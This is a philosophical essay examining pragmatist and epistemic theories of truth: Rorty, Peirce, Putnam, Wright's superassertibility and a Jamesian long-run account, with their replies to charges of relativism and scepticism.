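Richard Rorty is the pragmatist whom critics most often call a relativist. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979) he described truth as "what our peers will, ceteris paribus, let us get away with saying" ("ceteris paribus" means "other things being equal"). Read as a definition, this makes the ancients' belief that the earth was flat true, since their peers let them get away with saying it. Rorty later conceded that the phrase was provocative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also admitted that he tended to swing between trying to reduce truth to justification and accepting some form of minimalism, a kind of deflationism. A minimalist says that the ancients' belief was true only if the earth was flat, whatever their peers let them say.

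The phrase was part of Rorty's larger effort to get philosophers to stop thinking of knowledge as a mirror of the world and to explain the authority of our beliefs by what society lets us say. He called this "epistemological behaviorism". It is mainly a view about justification, and he later separated it from his view of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* (2001), he came to reject every attempt to explain truth in terms of something else, including justification.

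The remaining task was to describe how people use the word "true". They use it to endorse ("So true!"), to generalise ("All her predictions were true") and to caution, as when someone tells you that your claim is well supported but perhaps not true. The cautionary use is a problem for anyone who reduces truth to justification. If "true" meant "justified by our standards", the warning would be that what you said is justified but might not be justified by our standards, and it would no longer be a warning. Rorty took its point to be that a better audience might one day reject what we can justify to each other. That may be why we give the warning, but it is not quite what the warning means, because a better audience could also be mistaken. Someone who says that a bridge might not be safe, despite a good inspection report, is worried that the bridge might fail, not that future inspectors might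 reject the report.

Rorty (1982) answered the charge of relativism by comparing pragmatists to secularists who think that research into the will of God gets us nowhere. These secularists are not offering a rival theory of God, and pragmatists likewise have no "relativistic" theory of truth and "would simply like to change the subject". Rorty took relativism to be the view that every belief on some topic is as good as every other, which he rejected. He preferred to call himself ethnocentric, meaning that we have to judge beliefs by the standards of the culture that formed us, because we cannot get outside every culture. Unlike a relativist, he says that the belief in a flat earth is worse than ours, while acknowledging that he is judging by our standards.

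Putnam was not satisfied, although Rorty described their views as "almost, but not quite, the same" (quoted in Kitchen, *Foundationalism, Representationalism, and Truth*). Part of Putnam's complaint was that when we call a belief justified, we are evaluating the reasons for it, not just reporting that a community approves. A lone doctor who suspects that a standard treatment is harmful may have better reasons than all her colleagues, which would be impossible if justification were a matter of their approval. Rorty held that we have no notion of justification beyond the norms of thorough, open-minded discussion that people like him accept. This answers the objection when the colleagues refuse to listen, since they break those norms, but not when they hear the doctor out, follow every norm they have, and still fail to see how good her reasons are.

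Susan Haack, a philosopher who also draws on Peirce, called Rorty's view "vulgar pragmatism". She thinks standards of justification are good only if they indicate truth, and that someone who treats them only as social practices has no reason to prefer them to any others. Kitchen defends Rorty by arguing that Haack overlooks Rorty's distinction between two senses of "true" and so mistakes him for an anti-realist about truth. He also argues that Haack cannot meet her own demand, because she would have to show that her standards indicate truth. She calls this task ratification, and he thinks it is impossible.

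Kitchen's point about the two senses has some force against a reading based only on the 1979 phrase, but his point about ratification is weaker. It resembles Williams's argument that we cannot check our justified beliefs against the facts, and it is limited for the same reason, since standards can indicate truth even if nobody can prove that they do. Haack may have asked for too much and still be right about what makes standards good.

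### Does relativism refute itself?

Since Plato, philosophers have argued that anyone who says all truth is relative refutes herself by saying it. The usual argument is a dilemma:

1. The relativist claims that every truth is true only for the people who are justified in believing it.
2. This claim is itself either true for everyone or true only for some people.
3. If it is true for everyone, then at least one truth is not relative, and the claim is false.
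4. If it is true only for some people, then it is false for those who are justified in rejecting it, and the relativist cannot tell them that they are mistaken.

Only step 3 describes a contradiction, so a relativist should accept step 4. But it is hard for her to do this without making another absolute claim. If she says "Relativism is true according to my standards", that sentence seems to be true or false for everybody.

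The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* describes a dispute about this problem as it applies to justification. Paul Boghossian, a prominent critic of relativism, takes the relativist to replace "Copernicus's belief is justified" with "Copernicus's belief is justified according to the system I accept", which can be true absolutely. Crispin Wright objects that Boghossian has not taken the relativist's idea seriously, because the relativist holds that the original sentence can be true, but only relatively. John MacFarlane has worked this idea out in detail for sentences about knowledge. On his account, the truth of "Galileo knows that the earth revolves around the sun" depends on the standards of whoever is assessing the sentence, who may not be the person who said it. Two assessors can judge the same sentence differently without adding "according to my standards".

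The relativist's best answer is to assert relativism without qualification and accept that it is true as she assesses it and false as some others assess it. If someone asks whether that statement is absolutely true, she gives the same answer. She never contradicts herself, but she has a problem when she argues with an opponent who is justified in rejecting relativism, because by her own account it is false as he assesses it. MacFarlane avoids this problem because a theory about the word "knows" can be true for everyone, whereas someone who defines all truth by justification cannot make an exception for her own theory.

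The problem is worse for anyone who equates truth with what our own culture accepts. Most people in our culture who have considered the matter think that the earth's shape does not depend on what anyone accepts, and they have good reasons. By this definition, it is therefore true that truth does not depend on acceptance, which contradicts the definition. Rorty's claim that truth is what our peers let us get away with saying faces the same objection, because his own peers rejected it.

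Putnam suspected that Rorty's whole position was a self-refuting relativism, and accused him of trying to say, from a God's-eye view, that there is no God's-eye view. Rorty replied in 1993 that he was moving the discussion away from claims to knowledge and into "cultural politics", and was offering "suggestions about what we should try" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A suggestion that philosophers stop theorising about truth cannot be false, so it cannot refute itself. It can still be a bad suggestion, and to defend it Rorty has to make ordinary claims, for example that theories of truth have never helped anyone to find things out. But he can support these claims by ordinary standards, without a God's-eye view. The self-refutation argument therefore works against the 1979 phrase if we read it as a definition, but not against his later position.

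### Relativism about justification

Much of what people call relativism in Rorty is about justification, not truth. Everyone agrees that what a person is justified in believing depends on her evidence. Relativists about justification add that justification also depends on standards that differ between communities, and that no community's standards are more correct than any other's.

Rorty's example was the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine. Galileo argued from his telescope observations that the earth goes round the sun, and Bellarmine rejected this by appeal to Scripture. Rorty thought they disagreed about what counted as evidence on such a question, and that no neutral standard could settle that disagreement. Relativists infer that each man was justified by his own standards and that nothing more can be said about who was justified. This inference is weak because two people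 may have no neutral way to settle a dispute even though one of them has better standards. Bellarmine and Galileo also had more in common than the example suggests, since anyone who distrusted a telescope could check it by pointing it at a distant tower and then walking over to look.

Relativism about justification leads to relativism about truth only for someone who also defines truth by justification. Even if the relativist is right about Galileo and Bellarmine, the earth still went round the sun. Ayer accepted something like relativism about justification without accepting relativism about truth. He defined a rational belief as one that we reach by the methods we now consider reliable, and said that there is "no absolute standard of rationality". If we changed our methods, beliefs that are rational now might become irrational, but the facts would stay the same. Rorty's later position is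 similar. He can fairly be described as close to relativism about justification, but not as a relativist about truth.

Howard Sankey, who is not a relativist, thinks the best argument for relativism about justification comes from the ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics. To justify a standard of evidence, we have to appeal either to another standard, which needs justifying in turn, or to the same one, which is circular. No standard therefore has better support than any other, and beliefs can be justified only by local standards. Markus Seidel objects, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that this argument supports scepticism at least as much as relativism. If every standard is equally unsupported, it is hard to see why following the local one would justify any belief.

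Seidel's objection shows how relativism about justification can lead back to radical scepticism. Suppose that truth does not vary and that all standards of justification are equally good, including ones that recommend opposite beliefs on the same evidence. Then a belief that meets somebody's standards is no more likely to be true for that reason. To avoid this, a philosopher has to hold that some standards are better than others. A correspondence theorist can say that the better ones lead to true beliefs more often. A verificationist cannot say this without circularity, because she has already defined truth by those standards.

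## Truth as what ideal inquiry would accept

A philosopher can tie truth to ideal justification, so that it does not vary with the evidence people happen to have. Peirce held in the nineteenth century that a true belief is one that people would accept if they inquired for long enough. Putnam held in 1981 that it is one they would accept if they inquired in good enough conditions.

### Peirce on the end of inquiry

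In 1878 Peirce wrote that by the truth we mean the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and that the real is whatever this opinion represents. He thought that investigators might begin with opposite views, but the evidence would lead them to the same conclusion whether they liked it or not. His example was the speed of light, which people had measured by several unrelated methods, with results that drew closer together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by "fated" he meant only that something is sure to happen, without any superstition. The agreement has to come from investigation, which Peirce contrasted with other ways of settling opinion, such as ignoring contrary evidence or deferring to an authority. A belief would not become true because a government had silenced everyone who doubted it.

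Taken literally, Peirce's 1878 wording is a prediction. If human beings die out next century, they will leave many questions unanswered, and no opinion on those questions is fated to win agreement. Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*, quotes Bertrand Russell's joke that the last man on earth will be "entirely occupied in keeping warm and getting nourishment", so his opinions may be no wiser than ours.

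Peirce's later wording avoids this difficulty by changing "will" to "would". In 1901 he described truth as a statement's agreement with "the ideal limit towards which endless investigation would tend to bring scientific belief". In 1908 he wrote that if truth is a kind of satisfaction, it is the kind that people would find "if the inquiry were pushed to its ultimate and indefeasible issue". Just as an unscratched stone can be hard, a belief that nobody investigates any further can still be true, because it would survive investigation.

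On the view that philosophers now call Peircean, a belief is true exactly when investigators would accept it under ideal conditions that may never come about. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, doubts that Peirce ever clearly held this view. His doubt is reasonable about the 1878 passage, but the later passages come close to the view.

### Inquiry as a series with a limit

Legg takes the word "limit" in its mathematical sense. The numbers 3, 3.1, 3.14, 3.141 and so on have π as their limit because they eventually come within any margin of error of π, however small, and stay within it. None of them equals π and the calculation has no last step, but π is still a definite number. Peirce made the comparison himself, and hoped that the error in scientific statements would shrink in the same way. On Legg's reading, the "end" of inquiry is therefore its aim, not a time at which it stops.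 Because a series can have a limit without having a last member, this reading answers Rorty's complaint that an ideal audience for our beliefs is as impossible as a largest whole number.

The comparison suits measurements, which can become more precise, but not yes-or-no claims such as "The earth goes round the sun". A series of yes-or-no verdicts has a limit only if the verdict stops changing at some point. A true belief is then one that inquiry, continued without end, would at some time adopt and never again give up. We may already have reached this stage on many questions, as Legg says, but we cannot be sure which ones, since a later investigator could still find a mistake however many agree. Peirce also does not need a time at which every question has an answer. Each question could be answered eventually without all of them ever being answered, just as someone who counts for ever reaches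 every whole number eventually but at no time has reached them all.

W. V. Quine objected that "nearer than" has a clear meaning for numbers but not for theories. Legg replies that scientists can compare theories by their success in making new predictions. Copernicus's theory at first seemed to make some false predictions, for example that Venus should change noticeably in size during the year, but its striking successes won over a growing number of astronomers. Predictive success explains how one theory can be better than another, but it doesn't show that the better theory is nearer to what inquiry would finally accept. A theory can predict more than its predecessors and still rest on a basic mistake, as Ptolemy's did in keeping the earth at the centre. Peirce's account can probably do without a measure of distance between theories. Some of his defenders, including Cheryl Misak, require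 only that inquiry would produce a consensus.

Nobody has proved that inquiry converges, whereas mathematicians can prove that their methods for calculating π do. Opinion on a question could change back and forth for ever, or all the evidence there will ever be could support two theories equally well. In 1878 Peirce said that scientists were "fully persuaded" that investigation would give one answer to every question if they pushed it far enough. By 1908 he was more cautious, telling his correspondent Lady Welby that he did not claim it was certain that there was any belief a person would come to by inquiring far enough, only that such a belief "alone is what I call Truth". The Peirce scholar Christopher Hookway describes this as a move from treating truth as fated to treating it as a hope that guides inquiry.

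Legg thinks that inquirers who have this hope are more likely to find things out. That is plausible, but it is a reason to hope, not evidence that inquiry converges. Peirce also has to hope for more than a realist, who takes it for granted that the question under investigation has an answer and hopes to find it. Peirce has to hope that there is an answer at all, because on his account a question that inquiry would never settle has no true answer.

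### Putnam's ideal conditions

Putnam had already argued against metaphysical realism, on which even an ideal theory could be false, when he proposed in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that "truth is an idealization of rational acceptability". On this view, a statement is true if it would be justified under ideal conditions. He compared these conditions to the frictionless planes of physics. We cannot reach them or even be certain that we have come close enough. He offered this as an informal elucidation of truth, not a formal definition. Its two main ideas were that a statement's truth does not depend on whether people can justify it at present, though it does depend on justification of some kind, and that truth is stable, so that ideal conditions would never justify both a statement and its negation.

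The account correctly implies that the ancient belief in a flat earth was false even while it was justified. In a passage quoted in *Kant and Putnam*, Putnam argued that a statement can lose its justification but not its truth. The ideal conditions for judging the earth's shape are the same for the people who held that belief as for us, and they include evidence those people lacked. Nobody in those conditions would be justified in thinking the earth flat. Our belief that the earth is round is also true only if it would be justified in those conditions, which our present evidence does not guarantee. As Sankey points out, Putnam can therefore still distinguish knowledge from justified belief.

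People with all the relevant evidence could still disagree about how to weigh it, so the account requires ideal standards as well as ideal evidence. Putnam held that standards of justification can improve, so his ideal inquirers would not simply apply those of their own society. But it would be circular for him, as for a verificationist, to explain better standards as those that lead to truth more often. He could say only that we recognise improvements by using the standards we already have. This makes the account less informative than it first appears, but it does not make truth relative, provided that the ideal standards are the same for everyone.

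Many readers took Putnam to mean that there is a single perfect position for judging every statement. In 1990 he replied that he had never thought so. An ideal position for judging "There is a chair in my study" is to be in the study with the lights on, with good eyesight and a clear head, and to look. He added that we might as well drop talk of ideal conditions and speak of better and worse positions for judging particular statements.

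The philosopher Alan Musgrave objected that theories like Putnam's lead to idealism, since they make the world depend on what we think. Sankey sets out the argument, which in Putnam's terms runs as follows:

1. Necessarily, "Electrons exist" is true if and only if people would be justified in believing it under ideal conditions.
2. "Electrons exist" is true if and only if electrons exist.
3. So electrons exist if and only if people would be justified in believing in them under ideal conditions.
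4. So the existence of electrons depends on facts about justification.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. A perfect thermometer would read twenty if and only if the room is at twenty degrees, but the temperature does not depend on the thermometer. Putnam could say that ideal inquirers would believe in electrons because there are electrons. But then it is natural to add that the belief is true for the same reason. Ideal justification would then be a perfect sign of truth, which a correspondence theorist could accept, instead of an account of what truth is.

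### The dilemma for ideal justification

Fennell thinks that ideal justification has to do two incompatible things. It must be different enough from present justification to avoid relativism, and close enough to what we can achieve to avoid radical scepticism. He takes the resulting dilemma from Michael Williams:

1. Ideal conditions are either beyond our reach or within it.
2. If they are beyond our reach, we have little idea what they are, and truth is as remote as it was under the correspondence theory. This leads back to radical scepticism.
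3. If they are within our reach, truth is no longer sufficiently distinct from justification. This leads back to relativism.

Step 3 is weak because the conditions we could reach may not be the conditions we are in. Suppose a man on a journey justifiably believes, from memory, that the chair in his study is still there, but a burglar took it this morning. If he took the train home, he would be in a good position to judge and would see that he was wrong. On Putnam's account, his belief is justified but false.

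Suppose someone is in an ideal position to tell whether there is a chair in his room, and he believes that he sees one. It follows from Putnam's account that he is right. But the object could be a cardboard stage prop that looks exactly like a chair. We could require him to touch it and sit on it too. If we end up requiring whatever it takes to get the right answer, the account becomes empty, and Wright points out that even an extreme realist could accept it. If we stop at a definite list of ordinary conditions, a fallibilist will say that someone could meet all of them and still be mistaken.

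Timothy Williamson put a related difficulty to Wright. A good observer may sometimes misjudge what is in front of him even in perfect conditions, just as an expert cyclist sometimes falls off for no particular reason. Wright suggests that the theory could rely on what observers would believe in the great majority of cases. This deals with random slips, but not with the stage prop, which would fool nearly everyone who only looked. Putnam's remark about certainty is more helpful to a fallibilist. If we can never be certain that our conditions are good enough, we can always doubt a belief by doubting the conditions in which we formed it. But then we could be in ideal conditions without being able to tell, which brings back the worry in step 2.

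That worry is also less serious than Fennell thinks. Physicists cannot make a frictionless plane, but they can work out how objects would slide on one by studying smoother and smoother surfaces. So we can know a good deal about conditions we will never reach. Defenders of Peirce and Putnam can say that our present evidence is a guide to what further evidence would show, much as a poll of a thousand voters is a guide to the result of an election. The comparison is imperfect because physicists can measure friction and pollsters know how they chose their sample, but nobody can measure how far present inquiry is from the ideal.

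Even so, the gap between evidence and truth is smaller on this account than on the correspondence theory. A correspondence theorist has to explain why evidence is a guide to a world that might differ from what all possible evidence suggests. Putnam had to explain only why the evidence we have is a guide to the evidence we would have under ideal conditions. A sceptic about prediction can still question that, but Descartes's deceiver no longer gives her a reason to. If the evidence for a table would remain perfect under ideal conditions, then on Putnam's account there is a table. Realists will object that this rules out the deceiver too easily, but they can't also complain that it leaves as large a gap between evidence and truth as their own theory does.

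### Putnam's retreat to natural realism

Putnam gave up the theory around 1990. According to Sankey, a crucial reason was that Putnam changed his mind about perception. He had been troubled by how a mind could have any access to things outside it, and came to think that this problem repeated an old mistake. Earlier philosophers had separated an immaterial mind from the physical world, and he and others had separated the brain from everything outside the head. His new view, which he called "natural realism", a term he took from James, was that a woman who looks at a table perceives the table itself, not a mental image from which she has to infer the table. If that is right, there is no general problem of access to the world, and that problem was the main reason realism had seemed untenable to him.

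Putnam also gave up the idea that understanding a statement means being able to recognise what would verify it. In lectures published in 1994, he discussed Lizzie Borden, whom a Massachusetts jury acquitted in 1893 of murdering her father and stepmother. We may never be able to establish whether she killed them, but we understand the claim that she did. Putnam said that if the claim is true, it is true simply because she killed them with an axe. Truth goes beyond what we can recognise in this case only because we cannot always tell who killed someone, which is not mysterious.

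As Wright observes, the Borden murder case does not refute Putnam's earlier theory. A witness in the house at the time would have been well placed to judge whether Borden did it. The theory made the truth depend on what someone in that position would be justified in believing, and it did not require that we could be in that position ourselves. The case alone therefore gave Putnam no reason to abandon the theory, though lost facts and some logical counterexamples cause it more trouble.

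Putnam kept much of his opposition to metaphysical realism when he adopted natural realism. He still denied that the world consists of a fixed totality of objects, and that truth is a single fixed relation of correspondence between our words and those objects. Wright thinks he should also have kept a weaker tie between truth and justification. On Wright's principle, if people were to judge a claim in good enough conditions, it would be true if and only if they believed it. This does not define truth, since it does not apply to claims that nobody is in a good position to judge.

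Wright supports the principle by distinguishing two reasons why a truth might escape us. The first, which common sense accepts, is that we might live in the wrong place or at the wrong time, or not be clever enough. The second is that our experience might stand between us and the world like a screen, so that no creature anywhere could get at the facts behind it. Metaphysical realists allow for this second possibility. Natural realists reject it, so Wright concludes that for them an ideal theory still could not be false.

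This may be what Putnam should have said, but one of his examples suggests that he went further. He wrote that the conjecture that there are no intelligent extraterrestrials might be impossible to verify even in principle and still correspond to reality. Wright replies that someone with a good enough theory of how intelligent life arises, and of how matter is distributed in the universe, would take the right view of the question. But such a theory would presumably yield only a probability. It could make intelligent life elsewhere almost certain when, by a fluke, there was none. Wright sees that such cases would be counterexamples to his principle, and says that it is unclear from Putnam's text whether Putnam meant to allow them. If Putnam did, he accepted that the truth can differ from what even the best theory would justify, a position much closer to the realism he had attacked.

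### Superassertibility

Wright had meanwhile developed an epistemic account of his own. Wright (2001), in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, argues that the accounts associated with Peirce and Putnam idealise justification in the wrong way. Those accounts start from what a perfect state of information would justify, whereas Wright starts from ordinary information and considers whether the justification it provides would last. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, roughly defines a statement as superassertible if some available state of information justifies it and every achievable enlargement of that information does too. Hoffmann considers Wright's account the most promising theory of its kind.

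The shape of the earth shows how the definition works. Each row of the table adds to the information in the rows above it.

| Information | Does it justify "The earth is flat"? | Does it justify "The earth is round"? |
|---|---|---|
| The view across a plain | Yes | No |
| Ships that disappear hull first over the horizon | No | Partly |
| The earth's round shadow on the moon during eclipses | No | Yes |
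| Pictures from satellites | No | Yes |

"The earth is flat" was justified for someone who had only looked across a plain, but it was not superassertible, because more information would have removed the justification. "The earth is round" is superassertible if no achievable addition to the information in the last two rows would ever count decisively against it. It was superassertible in antiquity too, even for people who did not believe it, because they could have watched ships and eclipses. The definition requires only that the information be available. If people had to have it already, the statement would have become true only when they collected it.

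Superassertibility avoids both halves of Fennell's dilemma. Its definition includes only states of information that people could reach, so it does not involve perfect conditions. It also differs from present justification, which further information can always overturn. Nobody can prove that a statement is superassertible, because that would require surveying all the possible additions to our information. But we can have good evidence that it is, as we can for a general law.

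The word "achievable", however, brings back a version of the dilemma. If it covers only what people can find out from now on, burning the last document about an event could change whether a statement about it is superassertible, and truth would again vary with the evidence. If it covers everything that someone could have found out by being in the right place at the right time, truth no longer varies in this way, but we are back to asking what a well-placed observer would believe, as Putnam did.

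Edwards raises the further difficulty that many of our tests can give the wrong result even under ideal conditions. Suppose that a fair coin lands heads on all thirty tosses that anyone could make before it wears out. The results justify believing that the coin is biased, and no further tosses are possible. If nobody can examine the coin in any other way, "The coin is biased" is superassertible but false. Edwards revises the definition to allow for unreliable tests.

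Questions that evidence would never settle cause a logical problem, which Wright sets out for Peirce, for Putnam and for anyone else who says that every truth must have evidence available for it:

1. Suppose that no evidence is available for a statement or for its negation.
2. Then the statement is not true, because there is no evidence for it.
3. If a statement is not true, its negation is true.
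4. So the negation is true, and there must be evidence for it after all, which contradicts step 1.

It seems to follow that evidence must be available on one side or the other of every question, and nobody has reason to believe that. Wright responds by changing the logic. A philosopher who stops assuming that evidence either is or is not available for each statement can refuse to say that every question has an answer. But she can never say of a particular question that it has none, because steps 1 to 4 would refute that claim. This position is consistent, but a realist can admit that some questions are beyond us without changing the logic.

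Wright also has to show that a statement is superassertible if and only if things are as it says they are, since everyone in the debate accepts this equivalence for truth. Smith argues in *Superassertibility and the equivalence schema* that Wright's proof fails because it relies on a premise he has not properly supported. The equivalence is easier to believe for some subjects than for others. If a joke would go on seeming funny to people however much they learned about it and about themselves, it is hard to see what else it would need to be funny. But the coin could be fair whatever the tosses suggest. Wright does not hold that truth is the same property everywhere, and allows that in some areas it may be one that suits a realist better.

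## Truth as what stays justified in the long run

Wright's notion of superassertibility ties truth to ordinary justification that no further information would undermine. Fennell has a similar aim but starts from William James's description of how people revise their beliefs over time. On Fennell's long-run account, true beliefs are those that stay justified as inquiry continues. The account does not assume a final or ideal stage of inquiry.

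### Becoming true

James wrote that truth "happens to an idea" and that an idea "becomes true, is made true by events". Taken literally, this is relativism, because the belief that the earth is flat would have been true for as long as the evidence favoured it. Fennell therefore reads "becoming true" as James's phrase for the process in which people test a belief, confirm it and come to regard it as true.

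James may not always have meant this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he often seems to equate an idea's being true with its being verified, much as one might equate a person's wealth with her money. *The pragmatists on truth* (Tiercelin, 2014) cites the philosopher Richard Kirkham, who found support in James's writings for six views, including relativism, correspondence and coherence. No single reading will fit every passage, so it is better to judge Fennell's account on its merits.

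The account has three tests for a belief:

1. Verification by experience. What the belief leads us to expect keeps happening.
2. Consistency. The belief does not contradict our other beliefs.
3. Least disturbance. Accepting the belief means giving up as little as possible of what is already well established.

The third test comes from James's observation that people are very conservative about their beliefs. When a new experience conflicts with a person's old opinions, he tries changing one and then another until he finds an idea that accommodates the experience and leaves most of the old opinions unchanged. The belief that the earth is round and turns once a day does well on all three tests. It correctly predicts where the sun will be at a given hour and what satellite pictures will show, and it fits with the rest of astronomy.

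### The figure in the shop window

Fennell illustrates the tests with a man who sees a figure in a shop window across the street. He watches it for a long time without seeing it move and concludes that it is a mannequin. Then it moves. He now has four beliefs that cannot all be true: the figure is a mannequin, mannequins are inanimate, inanimate things do not move by themselves, and the figure moved by itself. He can restore consistency in several ways.

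| Possible revision | What he would have to give up | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The figure did not really move, and reflections in the glass misled him | One observation | The figure stays still when he crosses the road and looks closely |
| It is a shop assistant who had been standing very still | His belief about this figure | It moves again, or he sees sweat on its brow |
| Mannequins are not inanimate | Much of what he knows about mannequins and living things | Other mannequins turn out to breathe and eat |
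| Inanimate things can move by themselves | Much of physics | Stones and chairs start moving with nothing acting on them |
| A thing can move and be still at the same time | A law of logic | Giving up the law makes the rest of science much simpler |

Fennell describes the last revision as denying the law of excluded middle, but it breaks the law of non-contradiction. He includes it because he thinks even logic is open to revision in principle, and he quotes W. V. Quine's remark that people have proposed changing a law of logic to simplify quantum mechanics. But the man would be foolish to start with that revision, because the first two disturb far less and he can cross the road to find out which of them to make.

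The tests can conflict. If the man glimpses a movement once, his settled beliefs about mannequins give him good reason to dismiss it, but if he sees the figure move repeatedly, experience outweighs those beliefs. Fennell offers no formula for how many sightings that takes, and it would be unreasonable to ask for one.

This is a convincing description of how a sensible person makes up his mind, and a correspondence theorist could accept all of it. Fennell goes further by saying that the belief's truth "consists in" its ability to take the man smoothly from his old beliefs to his new experiences. A correspondence theorist would say that its truth consists in there being a mannequin in the window, and that this is why his later experiences go smoothly.

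### James on temporary and absolute truth

James distinguished between two kinds of truth. In a 1908 Harvard seminar, he complained that people use the same word for the beliefs they hold at the time and for something abstract that perhaps nobody will ever possess. Jackman's *Putnam, James and "Absolute" Truth* calls these "temporary" and "absolute" truth, using James's terms. Roughly, a claim is temporarily true if we are justified in asserting it now, and absolutely true if it would stay justified however long inquiry went on. Absolute truth is what Fennell calls being true.

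Philosophers disagree about whether absolute or temporary truth mattered more to James. Putnam thought absolute truth was the primary sense, and that James believed some of our beliefs already have it. Rorty thought James was mainly interested in temporary truth, and mentioned absolute truth only as a reminder that we may change our minds. Jackman points out that James often uses "truth" for the temporary kind without saying so. For example, James warned that the greatest enemy of one of our truths may be the others. Absolute truths could not conflict, so he must have been talking about temporary ones.

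Jackman also argues that James had reasons to doubt whether any belief would last. James saw common sense, science and philosophical criticism as three ways of thinking about the world, each better for some purposes and none clearly truer than the others. "There is a chair in my office" passes every test in everyday life, but some scientific frameworks do not include chairs. If people keep moving between such frameworks forever, the claim will keep passing and failing. James also thought that experience lacks the sharp boundaries of concepts, so any set of concepts will fit it badly somewhere.

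The example of the chair is not very persuasive, because a physicist who describes the contents of the office as particles does not have to deny that there is a chair. But the possibility that no belief lasts is a serious problem for Fennell. Jackman compares the word "true" to the word "saint", which can mean a holy person in heaven or a person whom the Catholic Church has canonised. Someone who stops believing in heaven can say that there are no saints, or go on calling canonised people saints. Similarly, if nothing is absolutely true, we can say that nothing is true, or use "true" for temporary truth. Jackman thinks that James would have used "true" for temporary truth, and that Peirce seems committed to saying that nothing is true. Neither option would suit Fennell, since he believes that there are truths, and equating truth with temporary truth is the relativism he set out to avoid.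 His account therefore depends on some beliefs lasting, and Jackman thinks it is an open question whether any will.

### The two definitions side by side

Let J(p,t) mean that the belief p passes the three tests at time t. The two definitions of truth are then as follows:

- **Relativism:** p is true at t if and only if J(p,t).
- **The long-run account:** p is true if and only if there is a time after which J(p,t) always holds.

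On the first definition, a belief can be true at one time and not at another. The second covers all later times, so a belief that is true by this definition was true before anyone had tested it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that James never said how long the long run should be. The second definition does not need a length, because one belief might start passing tests permanently next year and another in ten thousand years, and no finite run of successes is enough by itself.

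The table shows four possible records, where P means that the belief passes the tests at that time and F means that it fails.

| Record at times 1, 2, 3, 4 and afterwards | True at time 1, for the relativist? | True at time 4, for the relativist? | True on the long-run account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, P, P, P, then P for ever | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| P, P, F, F, then F for ever | Yes | No | No |
| F, F, P, P, then P for ever | No | Yes | Yes |
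| P, F, P, F, and so on for ever | Yes | No | No |

The flat-earth belief has a record like the second row, and the round-earth belief has one like the third. The first two rows are the same up to time 2, so people at that time would be equally justified in holding either of those two rows' beliefs, although only one is true. The long-run account thus separates truth from present justification and implies fallibilism about every belief we now hold.

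Like Peirce's account, the definition does not require a time at which every question has been answered. Kelly and Glymour (2022), in *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, distinguish a scientist who arrives at the complete truth all at once from one who eventually gets each sentence right, though not necessarily all by the same time. Fennell's definition requires only something like the second kind of success.

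In the fourth row, the belief never starts passing permanently, so it is not true. But its negation may pass exactly when the belief fails, in which case the negation is not true either. This is a problem because most people think that if it is not true that the earth is round, then the earth is not round. To keep this principle, Fennell would need either Wright's change of logic or an assumption that every question eventually gets a lasting answer.

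### Can any belief be true?

Fennell says that a proposition "never actually attains the status of being-true" and is always still becoming true. He also says that true beliefs are those that pass the tests in the long run. These claims are incompatible on the definition above. If "The earth is round" will pass the tests from now on, it already satisfies the definition, even though the long run isn't over.

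A woman who smoked her last cigarette in March gave up for good in March, although nobody could have been sure of it then, since she might have started again in April. Similarly, a belief can be true now because of how it will hold up later. But it never reaches a point where its whole record is in and nobody could overturn it. Fennell probably means this, and he would do better to say that no belief is ever finally established.

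If we take his statement literally, no belief is ever true, including the belief that the earth is round. Good evidence for a belief would then be no reason to think it true, because we would know in advance that it was not. That is radical scepticism, which the account was supposed to avoid.

Fennell also describes well-tested beliefs as approaching truth. This is misleading if it means that, under this definition, a belief gets closer to truth with every test it passes. Ptolemy's astronomy passed tests for centuries before it failed, and it was not nearly true in its last year. A long record may be evidence that a belief will last, but it does not bring the belief closer to lasting forever.

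### Does a later belief correct an earlier one?

Fennell thinks we can get an objective standard by comparing our present beliefs with later ones that meet the same tests, without comparing them with the world itself or with what people would believe in ideal conditions. Since any of our present beliefs could conflict with a later one, we cannot equate what we believe now with the truth.

Comparing two beliefs can show that they conflict, but not which is mistaken. If skirts are long one year and short the next, we conclude that the fashion has changed, not that the short skirts corrected the long ones. A relativist can treat beliefs the same way and say that it used to be true that the earth was flat and is now true that it is round. Comparing beliefs from different times doesn't contradict her, but the long-run definition does, because it requires a true belief to stay justified for ever.

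Fennell could reply that beliefs, unlike skirts, have to pass the test of experience. The man outside the shop cannot keep the figure still by expecting it not to move. This is a good reply, but it makes experience the source of objectivity, so later beliefs are better only when they take more experience into account. If a society burned its libraries and went back to believing in a flat earth, its beliefs would be later than ours but worse.

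The test of least disturbance creates a further difficulty, because what disturbs a person's beliefs least depends on what she already believed. Jackman gives the example of people who once believed both that whales are fish and that fish are a natural kind. The evidence showed that these beliefs conflict, but not which one to give up. We gave up the first. People who were mainly interested in what fishing fleets catch could have given up the second and gone on calling whales fish. This difference is harmless, because they would have meant something else by "fish". But suppose that two communities used their words in the same sense, started from different beliefs and settled permanently on opposite answers. Each answer would satisfy the long-run definition for the community that gave it, and the result would be relativism. To prevent this, Fennell has to require, as Peirce did, that everyone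 who inquired would reach the same answer.

He also needs to say whether the definition covers only tests that people actually carry out. Suppose humans die out in the year 3000. If only actual tests count, nobody will ever overturn the last generation's verdicts, so the last people alive could not be wrong about anything they were justified in believing. To avoid this, he has to take J(p,t) to mean that p would pass the tests at t if people were still inquiring. Peirce made the same change from "will" to "would". Jackman thinks James could have accepted it too, since James considered a verifiable belief as good as a verified one. But inquiry could continue in many ways, and a belief might last in only some of them. Wright avoided this ambiguity by requiring a superassertible statement to survive every achievable addition to our information.

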